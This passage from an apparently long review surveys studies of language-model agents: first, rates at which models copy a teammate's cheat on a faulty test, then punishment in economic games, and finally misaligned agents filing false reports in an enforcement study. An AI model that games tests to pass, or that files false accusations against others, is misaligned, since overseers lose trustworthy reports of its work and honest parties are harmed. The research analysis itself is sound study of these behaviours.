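About four-fifths of Vaid's agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, and the first 14 experiments used only that model. The last three experiments added four more OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude did not copy the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Ozer and colleagues found equally large differences. The table shows the share of agents that cheated with each kind of teammate.

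| Model | Silent | Honest | Admits cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek accounts for most of both average effects. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score was not caused by conformity, because its agents never read the teammate's message, and 86 percent of them had passed the faulty test on their first run, before the teammate wrote anything. The instructions were looser than Vaid's, prohibiting changes to the test file but not explicitly ruling out other ways around the test. They also told each agent that it had already failed three times.

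In both studies Claude resisted and some OpenAI models cheated readily, but Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained small open models to cheat, then showed other models ten of the resulting submissions, all for different tasks and all marked as having passed. The first column below gives the share of first attempts that copied the cheat. The second gives how often the model cheated after seeing the test results, counting only tasks on which its first attempt failed.

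| Model | First attempt | After failing and seeing test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The conflict comes partly from the prompts. In this experiment they did not forbid the cheat, so models that copied it showed poor judgment but did not disobey an instruction. GPT-5.5's near-zero rate also depended on stopping after one attempt.

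The rest probably comes from comparing different model versions. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave similar impossible tasks to 44 model versions working alone. The version explained 44 percent of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained 5 percent. Later versions cheated less, and in several families a new version cheated far less than its predecessor, so a ranking of companies based on any of these studies would soon be out of date.

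### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent that spots the faulty test could warn the others. In Vaid's experiments, how well a warning worked depended on when it arrived. A chat message reduced copying when the cheat carried no label, but warnings largely failed once the system had accepted the cheat. A note that an honest agent wrote above its own code in an accepted record had no effect.

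This fits the permission explanation fairly well. Before acceptance, the agents have only a teammate's warning to indicate whether the act is allowed. After acceptance, the warning conflicts with the system's decision, and the agents follow the system. The audit line reduced copying even after acceptance, probably because it reported that the system had reversed its decision.

Vaid recommends withholding the "accepted" label until code has passed hidden tests, making sure warnings reach the team before the code is accepted, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. The first looks the most dependable because it does not require anyone to speak up.

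Agents may not warn each other unless a researcher arranges it. Vaid's warnings came from a model following a fixed prompt. When Ozer and colleagues let agents choose how to respond to a cheating teammate, 332 of 420 read its admission, but only two, both Claude Opus 5.5, replied with disapproval in the chat. The agents had been told not to discuss their tasks, which may have kept others quiet. The Claude models did mention the teammate's cheating in about nine out of ten final reports, but these went to the user, too late to influence the team.

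## When a model pays to punish, and whom

Agents in the cheating experiments hardly ever objected to a teammate who broke the rules, but they had no way to penalise one. In economic games, researchers let an agent pay a stated price to penalise another player and record whether it does. Many models pay, often more readily than people, though they don't always punish the player one would expect.

### An outsider watches an unfair split

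Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, adapted Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party punishment experiment for language models. The agent is an outsider who watches 60 rounds, each with two new strangers:

1. Player 1 divides 30 points with Player 2, who has no say. The split is either equal or favours Player 1, from 16–14 up to 20–10.
2. The agent reports how pleasant and how intense its feelings are, each as a number from −100 to 100.
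3. The agent has 10 points of its own and may pay a set price, from 0 to 9 points, to wipe out Player 1's earnings. Player 2's share stays the same either way.
4. The agent reports its feelings again.

The 60 rounds cover every combination of six splits and ten prices. The agent never meets the same players again, so a purely selfish agent would never pay to punish.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,017 agents per model. Each agent had a persona built from the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one of 1,017 human participants. All four models punished more than the people did. The paper expresses the gap as an odds ratio:

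odds ratio = [*p*(model) ÷ (1 − *p*(model))] ÷ [*p*(people) ÷ (1 − *p*(people))]

where *p* is the chance of punishing. The ratio was 11.7 for o3-mini, 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. In a situation where people punish half the time, these ratios imply rates of about 92, 97 and 98 percent. (The ratio given for DeepSeek-V3, 8.4, doesn't match the regression coefficient printed beside it, which implies a far larger gap.)

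People's odds of punishing rose steadily as the split became more unequal, and fell by about 55 percent for every three points added to the price of punishing. The models behaved more as if they were applying a rule. They punished much more at 16–14 than at 15–15, and punishment then stayed high, so a slightly unequal split drew about as much of it as the most unequal one. Price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

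The prompt may explain part of the jump. It told agents that an equal split may be fair and that no other split is fully fair, and the models' behaviour changes exactly between equal and unequal splits. The weak response to price is not very surprising either, since an agent's points buy nothing. But people still responded to the price, even though their points were worth only 0.01 yuan each.

### Asking about feelings

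Liu and colleagues argue that emotion drives the models' punishment. The models do tend to punish more when they report less pleasant feelings. Across unfair splits, the correlation was −0.73 in o3-mini and −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 in people. The researchers then ran the game without the questions about feelings, to see whether asking them affected the models' choices.

The regression implies that the questions roughly doubled the odds of punishing in people and in o3-mini, and raised them about 5-fold in DeepSeek-R1, 11-fold in DeepSeek-V3 and 170-fold in GPT-3.5.

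This is good evidence that the questions change the decision, but much weaker evidence of an emotion-like state. A model that has just written "−60" has that number in its context when it chooses, and punishing is the natural way to continue. Asking about feelings also implies that they should count in the decision. With human participants, Liu and colleagues substituted arithmetic questions to check whether answering any question would have the same effect, but they report no such check for the models. A model that had merely learned from text that angry people punish would also punish more after reporting anger, so the result does not rule out an association inherited from training text, although they say it does.

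The odds ratios above come from the runs with these questions, so they probably overstate how often the models punish when a prompt only offers the option.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*. They ran a very similar 60-round task with five models and 104 people, and recorded only the choice to accept or punish. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o behaved most like people. They accepted fair splits and punished unfair ones, though they punished the most unfair splits more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair splits, almost regardless of the cost. Llama 3 8B also punished often but distinguished less between mild and severe unfairness, and Qwen 2.5 7B seldom punished at all.

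GPT-3.5's behaviour looks far more human here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The questions about feelings probably distorted its behaviour there, though the two studies' different personas and sampling settings could also explain the difference.

### Newer models punish less

The August 2026 version of *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives plain punishment rates for ten models, including several newer ones. Its 1,017 human participants appear to be the same people, since the average age and questionnaire scores match. The table pairs two models from each developer by their scores on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

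| Developer | Lower-scoring model | Punished | Higher-scoring model | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 44.4% | GPT-5 | 32.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9% | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 82.7% | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 57.9% |

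People punished in 35.1 percent of rounds. If the rounds were the same as in *Outraged AI*, 50 of the 60 splits were unfair, so an agent that punished every unfair split and no others would punish in 83.3 percent of rounds. Qwen3 Instruct's rate was within one percentage point of that.

Lei and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability over-punish and that the most capable ones are more restrained. But the effects of ability and developer are hard to separate with only ten models. The four highest punishment rates all came from DeepSeek and Alibaba models, while the two models that scored lowest on the exam, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, punished at rates fairly close to people's. A more cautious reading is that developers differ a lot, and that within each of the five the higher-scoring model punished less.

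That decline continues below the human level. Gemini 3 Pro punished less than half as often as people, and it is about a year old, so current models could punish even less. It is no longer accurate to say that language models in general punish more than people do.

The study also came close to giving its agents a goal. The system prompt told them to forget that they were AI models, and an example adds that their decisions must reflect "Conscientiousness and Prosocial values".

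Lei and colleagues also tested which decision rules could reproduce the models' choices. A rule with a fixed dislike of unequal splits predicted at least 85 percent of each model's choices. They favour a more elaborate account, in which an agent adjusts its beliefs after each round. But after they penalised the extra parameter, the adjustment improved the fit for only three of the ten models (GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models). A fixed rule did as well or better for the other seven, much as one would expect from a social heuristic.

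### Victims and bystanders

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used no personas and no questions about feelings. They gave each model three punishment games, 100 times each:

- **Ultimatum game.** A partner will offer the model some share of 100 points. The model states the smallest offer it would accept, and a lower offer leaves both with nothing. A higher minimum means more willingness to punish a stingy partner.
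- **Second-party punishment.** The model has given its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, and the partner has given nothing back. The model may pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.
- **Third-party punishment.** Participant B has taken from participant C, gaining 30 points and costing C 50. The model may pay 6 points to remove 30 from B.

The table compares ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developer.

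| Model | Smallest acceptable offer | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 79% | 100% |

Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models cooperate less and enforce norms less. Cooperation fell in all four model families they tested, but norm enforcement fell consistently only in OpenAI's and Google's. DeepSeek-R1 punished less than DeepSeek-V3 as a victim, yet it demanded more than twice as much in the ultimatum game and punished every time as a bystander. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same mixed pattern with extended reasoning on. The effect of reasoning on punishment therefore varies by model and game, even though a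 model that reasoned only about its own points would never give up any to punish in these games.

GPT-4o's results are the oddest. It punished 98 percent of the time on behalf of a stranger but 13 percent of the time when it had lost points itself, so anger at a personal loss can't explain its behavior. Helpfulness training may make a model more tolerant of harm to itself than of harm to others. But the offences also differ, because the partner merely keeps what it has when the model is the victim, while B takes from C and destroys 20 points in doing so. A fair comparison would keep the offence the same and change only the victim.

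These prompts come closer than most to testing whether models punish without being told to. They state no goal, describe good strategies as uncertain, and refer to punishing as removing points, though the second-party game does mention a "penalty phase". But they still list punishment as an option and state what the punisher gives up. They also always list punishment first, as Option A, which is a weakness because the order of two actions substantially changed one model's cooperation in Bin Tareaf's tests.

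### What a persona changes

GPT-4o also defaulted to third-party punishment in a different design. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, had GPT-4o agents watch a player who held $10 and gave a partner nothing. The agent could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without personas, every agent punished, even at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which allows varied answers.

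Human participants differ, so Cross and colleagues gave the agents personas with different backgrounds and traits and had each agent consider what kind of person it was dealing with. The punishment rate fell to 64.8 percent when the agent's next partner would learn of its decision, and to 48.9 percent when the decision was private.

The agents had some reason to care whether others knew they had punished. In a second stage, partners entrusted 50 percent of their money to agents that had punished and 41 percent to agents that had not. The punishers deserved the extra trust, since they returned 55 percent of what they received, compared with 45 percent for the others.

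Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point drop in private to reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic moral motives. The reputation effect is plausible and resembles the effect of a named ballot on conformity. The moral explanation is harder to accept, because the private rate depends on which personas the researchers wrote, and because each agent, before deciding, had to describe how it weighs fairness against its own payoff. With more selfish personas, the same model would have punished less in private.

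The comparison shows that the personas did not cause the punishment. GPT-4o punished every time without a persona, and adding personas stopped some agents from punishing. Simulations that rely on personas can therefore understate a model's own tendency to punish.

### Choosing a target in a group

Each of these tasks gives the agent one possible target, who has usually just done something unfair. It decides whether to punish, but not whom. A public goods game is a harder test because the agent sees what several members contributed and can punish any of them, including the most generous.

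Teo added this stage to the game with Qwen 2.5 models. After each round, an agent could anonymously assign up to 10 points to each of the other three members, at the usual price of 1 token to remove 3. Teo then fitted a line to the results:

punishment received = constant + slope × target's contribution

A negative slope means that low contributors received more punishment, as one would hope. A positive slope means that high contributors did.

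| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope over all rounds | 0.07 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Slope in the first round | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.01 | −0.54 | 1.04 | −0.30 |
| Correlation of punishment received with punishment dealt next | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Three of the six model sizes clearly punished high contributors more than low ones, two hardly distinguished between them, and only the largest leaned toward punishing low contributors more. At 1.5 billion parameters, a member who contributed 15 tokens received about 6 more units of punishment than one who contributed 5. Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size.

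People punish cooperators too, but the resemblance is limited. Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some cities punished generous and stingy members equally harshly, which would correspond to a slope near zero, well below Teo's 0.62. The comparison is also loose, because Teo's slope doesn't account for what the punisher gave, which is part of Herrmann and colleagues' definition of antisocial punishment.

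The likely motive is different as well. Human antisocial punishment looks like revenge by people who have just been punished. Among the models, the last row of the table shows almost no link between how much punishment an agent received in one round and how much it dealt out in the next. Teo adds that the 1.5B and 14B models already targeted high contributors in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. The 7B model, however, began by punishing low contributors and targeted high ones only later.

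The retaliation test has a possible flaw. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions and doesn't mention any punishment the agent has received. If that was all the agents saw at this stage, they didn't know they had been punished, and the correlation would have been close to zero even if the model was inclined to retaliate. The first-round slopes are better evidence against revenge.

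A more mundane explanation is that small models misunderstand the task. The prompt shows a number beside each member and asks for another, so a weak model might respond to a large number with a large number. It might also mistake "points" for a reward. Teo did not test whether the models understood that the points did harm.

Teo tested the wording by calling the same penalty a punishment, a deduction, a fee or just points. No label had a consistent effect on final contributions. Of the four labels, "punishment" went with the highest contributions at 14B and the lowest at 7B. This inconsistency makes it unlikely that the models were reacting to a loaded word, but final contributions don't show whom the models punished. For that, Teo reports only that the slopes changed substantially with the wording, and therefore treats the targeting result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

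There was also a problem with reading the answers. When the program could not find a number in an agent's reply, it recorded zero punishment. Teo argues that this lowers the total amount of punishment without affecting the slopes much. But even if a share *f* of the replies failed at random, the slope would shrink in proportion:

measured slope = (1 − *f*) × true slope

If half the replies were unreadable, the slope would halve. Small models are probably worse at following the required format, so unreadable replies could partly explain the flat result at 0.5B. But random failures would not turn a negative slope positive, so they can't explain why models of three sizes punished high contributors.

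Some models therefore punish defectors in some designs. The evidence is strongest when a fairly capable model sees a single wrongdoer and can penalise it at low cost. Even then, GPT-4o usually did not punish an offence against itself, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted most unfair splits. These studies give much weaker support to the stronger claim that models pick defectors out of a group. The support consists of a modest slope from Qwen 2.5 32B, and smaller models in the same family more often punished cooperators.

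## What punishment does to cooperation in agent groups

In most of the human experiments described earlier, people contributed more to a common pot once they could punish each other. Testing whether the same is true of language models requires comparing groups whose members can punish with otherwise identical groups whose members can't, and some of the best-known studies lack this comparison. In studies that include it, punishment has more often lowered cooperation or left it unchanged than raised it.

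### Ten generations of donors

An early comparison, from December 2024, used models that are now old. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play the donor game:

1. Twelve copies of one model each write a short strategy and receive 10 units.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them off. One agent in each pair gives away as much as it likes, and the other receives double that amount.
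3. Before giving, the donor learns what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. No two agents meet twice.
4. The six richest agents survive. Six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations.

The prompt gives agents the goal of finishing with as many units as possible. A donor loses the units it gives and gets nothing back from the recipient, so giving benefits the donor only if later donors reward generosity. The group gains a lot from giving because donated units double each time. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

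Without punishment, donations grew over the generations in three of five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. GPT-4o agents became less generous in every run, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made gains that tended to collapse. The Claude strategies grew more elaborate, and one from the tenth generation cut donations to any recipient that had just given less than 24 percent. Cutting donations in this way already sanctions the recipient, and it also saves the donor units.

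Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend *x* units to remove 2*x* from the recipient. Average wealth rose in the Claude groups, fell sharply in the Gemini groups and hardly changed in the GPT-4o groups.

Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters. A donor that spends 5 units on punishment leaves the group 15 units poorer, whereas donating those 5 units would have made it 5 units richer. The loss compounds because nobody can donate the destroyed units in later rounds. Punishment did not make the agents more generous, which was the only way it could have made up for these losses.

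The Claude result is harder to explain, because Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Six pairs met in each of 12 rounds, and the researchers ran each generation's game twice, so the whole experiment of five runs of ten generations had 7,200 encounters and about four punishments.

So few punishments can't have disciplined many free-riders. The threat alone may have been enough, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and people also contribute more as soon as punishment becomes possible. But chance is about as likely an explanation. Without punishment, the two Claude runs that failed began with average donations of 44 and 47 percent, and the three that succeeded began with 50, 53 and 54 percent. When a few percentage points at the start decide the outcome, one or two extra successes among five runs are weak evidence that punishment helped.

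### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chooses to join either a group whose members can reward and punish each other or a group whose members can't. It then contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides among the members.

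Members of the sanctioning group can spend up to 20 additional tokens. Each token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. The prompt includes these rules but no goal.

The researchers sorted the models into four patterns:

- **Increasingly cooperative.** Contributions start high and stay high or rise, and agents mostly choose the sanctioning group. All four traditional models (those without reasoning training) fit this pattern.
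- **Increasingly defecting.** Agents leave the sanctioning group and contributions fall toward zero, as happened with o1-mini.
- **No change.** Agents keep contributing about the same amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever the others do. This describes o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort.
- **Unstable.** Agents swing between cooperating and defecting, as with o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort.

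The averages hide one effect of punishment that the rules make it possible to work out. Every contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the total, rewards only move tokens around, and every token spent on punishment destroys 4, the one spent and the three removed. An agent that neither contributes nor punishes keeps 40 tokens. (Agents outside the sanctioning group evidently keep the second 20 as well, since o1-mini agents averaged almost 40 while mostly staying out.) The average payoff per round is therefore

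payoff = 40 + 0.6 × contribution − tokens lost to punishment

The last column of the table solves this for the loss.

| Model | Share of tokens contributed | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
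| GPT-4o | 69% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

At high effort, o3-mini agents contributed more than agents using any other reasoning model but earned the least. Their contributions created about 7.5 tokens per agent in each round, and punishment destroyed about 10.6, so they would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o agents contributed only slightly more, hardly ever punished, and earned the most.

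The design comes from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, in which people contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens. By the end, 93 percent of them had joined the sanctioning group. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama's agents thus matched the human level of contribution with a very different mix of sanctions.

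Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that models whose agents joined the sanctioning group more often also tended to do better. But agents chose their own group, and a model inclined to cooperate may favour both high contributions and a group that rewards them. No condition removed the sanctioning group, so the experiment can't show that sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o's results suggest that punishment, at least, was unnecessary.

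The title's claim about reasoning should also be treated with caution. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and one of them, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. However, the high-effort o3-mini result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run. The agents' stated reasons are consistent with the claim. In the group without sanctions, an o1-mini agent argued that it would earn the most by contributing nothing because nobody could penalise it.

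More recent evidence suggests that the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has narrowed because non-reasoning models have become less cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., April 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not reasoning is switched on.

### The same game with and without punishment

The clearest comparison comes from the public goods game in SILICA, a set of five games that Bin Tareaf released in August 2026 to check whether agent groups behave like people. He ran the game on twelve open models, 30 times on most of them, first without the option to punish.

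People in such games typically contribute about half their points in the first round and 15 percent in the tenth. Eight of the eleven models with enough data began within 10 percentage points of the human first-round figure, but only one of the eleven contributed less by the end. Seven finished higher than they started, and three finished at the same level.

| Players | First round | Tenth round |
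|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% |

The game itself can produce the human pattern. When Bin Tareaf replaced the models with a simple program that contributes based on what others give, contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent.

Final contributions fell significantly when punishment was available in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points. In a typical model, agents punished in 97 percent of runs and spent 2.5 points each per round on it. The more a model's agents spent, the further its contributions dropped (rank correlation −0.84 across eleven models). Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

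Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand that they can punish, and do so, but that they give less after being punished, whereas people give more.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Qwen3 8B agents all gave everything and Qwen3 14B agents all gave exactly half, so no agent in those groups stood out as a free-rider. Their uniform contributions may explain why they did not punish, rather than result from the lack of punishment. In other models, falling contributions could also have provoked more punishment.

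The account also assumes that punishment fell on those who gave too little. In Teo's tests of the Qwen 2.5 family, several models punished high contributors more than low ones, including the 7B and 14B sizes, both among Bin Tareaf's twelve models. If agents are punished for giving, giving less is sensible rather than backward. People seem to react similarly, since contributions were lowest in the cities where antisocial punishment was most common. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that controls who gets punished, for instance with a scripted member who punishes only low contributors.

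Punishment also had little room to raise contributions in four of the eleven models, which reached at least 97 percent by the tenth round without it. This explains the lack of increases, but it doesn't explain why some contributions fell. Teo likewise found slightly lower contributions with punishment than without it.

### A lake with hidden rules

Games that spell out every payoff may lead a model to recall how such games usually go. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to avoid this by not telling agents how their actions turn into payoffs. Ten villagers fish in a shared lake, and each chooses an effort between 0 and 1. The prompt says how many fish a villager needs each day to survive, but does not explain how effort becomes a catch or how fast the fish breed. The program calculates the new stock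 from *S*, the number of fish left after the day's fishing:

next stock = *S* + *rS*(1 − *S* ÷ 300)

The growth rate *r* is 0.2 in a harsh setting and 0.6 in a rich one. The lake regrows fastest when it is half full, producing 15 new fish a day in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one, so ten villagers can take an average of 1.5 or 4.5 fish each a day without depleting the lake. They have to discover this limit from experience.

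After fishing, each agent may punish another. It also sees how much effort the others made and how well they have done, so it can imitate the successful ones. Finally, the agents propose rules for the community and vote on them.

Each villager receives a personal motto, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant"). Each is prompted to decide whether to punish villagers who violate its motto or the community's rule, and the prompt includes both the penalty and what the punisher loses by imposing it. The payoffs are therefore hidden for fishing but not for punishment, and the prompt comes close to stating the purpose of punishment. The paper's list of settings puts the punisher's loss at zero, at least for the simple rule-following programs used to check the simulation.

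Gupta and colleagues write that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different models. Their evidence about punishment comes from the rule-following programs, whose cooperation collapsed faster after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15, but they never switched it off for the language models.

They did remove imitation and voting. The lake communities lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. A shared rule that everyone could read seems to have helped more than copying successful neighbours, who are sometimes successful because they overfish. Groups that started with selfish mottos lasted 38.2 of a possible 50 rounds with voting alone.

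Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation here, because a run also ends as soon as one villager starves. Some altruistic groups of smaller models failed in the rich setting because they fished too little, even though plenty of fish remained in the lake.

### Diners who know their parts

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) adapts to language-model agents Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model, in which punishment can keep almost any custom in place. It uses the diner's dilemma, in which friends agree to split a restaurant bill. Anyone who orders the expensive meal pays only part of the extra cost, so each is tempted to order it and all end up with a larger bill.

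Eight Llama 3 70B agents ate in two groups of four. The researchers gave each one a strategy from the 1992 model:

- A **cooperator-punisher** orders the cheap meal and punishes anyone who doesn't.
- An **easy-going cooperator** orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A **reluctant cooperator** orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then cooperates.
- A **moralist** orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish them.

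After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and may take over that agent's strategy. The program makes this decision, not the model:

chance of switching = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(own payoff − other's payoff))

If the other agent is 3 points ahead, the chance is 95 percent. If the two are level, it is 50 percent.

The researchers tested two starting mixes, each with three settings for the points that the punisher and the target lost, and ran each combination once. When the punisher lost 1 point and the target lost 3 or 6, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators. When the model set these losses, reluctant cooperators took over, in one mix by the second meal.

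The agreement with Boyd and Richerson is unsurprising because the researchers wrote most of the behaviour behind it into the prompts. They told the punishers to punish and the reluctant cooperators to give in when punished, and the agents followed their assigned strategies without error. The experiment shows that the model can act out these roles in ordinary language, but it can't show that a model would punish without being assigned that role, or that punishment would change the behaviour of an agent that hadn't been told to respond to it.

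The version with costs set by the model is the most informative because it leaves the model something to decide. Its penalties were apparently too weak to make defection unprofitable. That result comes from two simulations of eight agents, and random switching between equally successful strategies can easily tip a group that small either way.

No agent in the study had a strategy of punishing others for ordering the cheap meal, so the study tested only the 1992 model's prediction that punishment can sustain cooperation. The model also predicts that punishment can protect a harmful custom, which remains an open question for language models.

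### When the enforcers cheat

So far, every agent in a group has been a copy of the same model, and none has had a reason to use punishment dishonestly. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) examined mixed groups that compete for rewards. Some agents marketed products on social media, some ran rival chatbot services, and some fished from a shared lake. All received rules of conduct, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report others for breaking them. Under the simplest scheme, any report permanently removed the reported agent from the simulation.

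Half the agents in each group were misaligned. In the main version, the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to reporting or the three settings. These agents broke the rules more often than the rest and also filed false reports against innocent competitors.

In the marketing and chatbot settings, the scheme removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. It worked much better in the lake setting, where the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent gains from reporting the right culprit. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not.

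False reports resemble antisocial punishment because both penalize cooperators. But unlike the models that punished high contributors in Teo's game, these agents had something to gain from false reports. They also gave up nothing when they reported others, so the study is about peer enforcement in general, not costly punishment.

Checking each report before acting on it helped in all twelve combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent, but it still lets a false accuser try again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well in some settings, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents also make mistakes.

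The most dependable scheme gave each agent a reputation and counted its reports accordingly:

reputation = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + penalty)

Here *v* is the number of reports that passed the check. The first false report adds *k* to the penalty, the second adds 2*k*, the third 3*k*, and so on. With *k* = 3, an agent with three valid reports and three false ones has a penalty of 18 and a reputation of 0.21. If each false report added only 1, the agent's reputation would be 0.56, close to the 0.67 that every agent starts with, and it could keep mixing true and false accusations indefinitely.

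The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It relies on a separate model to check reports, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test adversaries that try to fool that checker. The gain also comes from deciding whose accusations to believe. The standard public goods game lacks this step, so a member's points take effect no matter how it has used them before.

### Punishment against a trusted middleman

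*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) used a simulated market to compare punishment after an offence with arrangements that can prevent the offence. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and benefit only from consuming the other two, so they have to trade. An agent that accepts an offer can cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back. The prompt gives every agent one goal, which is to maximise its own benefit.

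Agents could send messages in every condition, and seven conditions each added one arrangement to this baseline. Under costly sanctions, an agent could anonymously spend 1 unit of its own benefit to remove 3 from anyone. Under mediation, two traders could hand their deal to the program, which ensured that both delivered. The researchers also added 4 scripted cheats after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The table shows the average benefit that honest agents accumulated.

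| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, before any scripted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Dropping and adding trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| External regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

The market with costly sanctions performed worst, 43 percent below a market with no enforcement. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, since each agent would rather let others pay to punish a cheat. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had paid for sanctions, the market should have performed about as well as the one with messages only. The shortfall was also almost as large in the first 50 rounds, before the scripted cheats arrived. Either the agents bought sanctions and destroyed a lot of value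 with them, or the possibility of an anonymous penalty made them trade less. Counting the sanctions they bought would help determine which happened.

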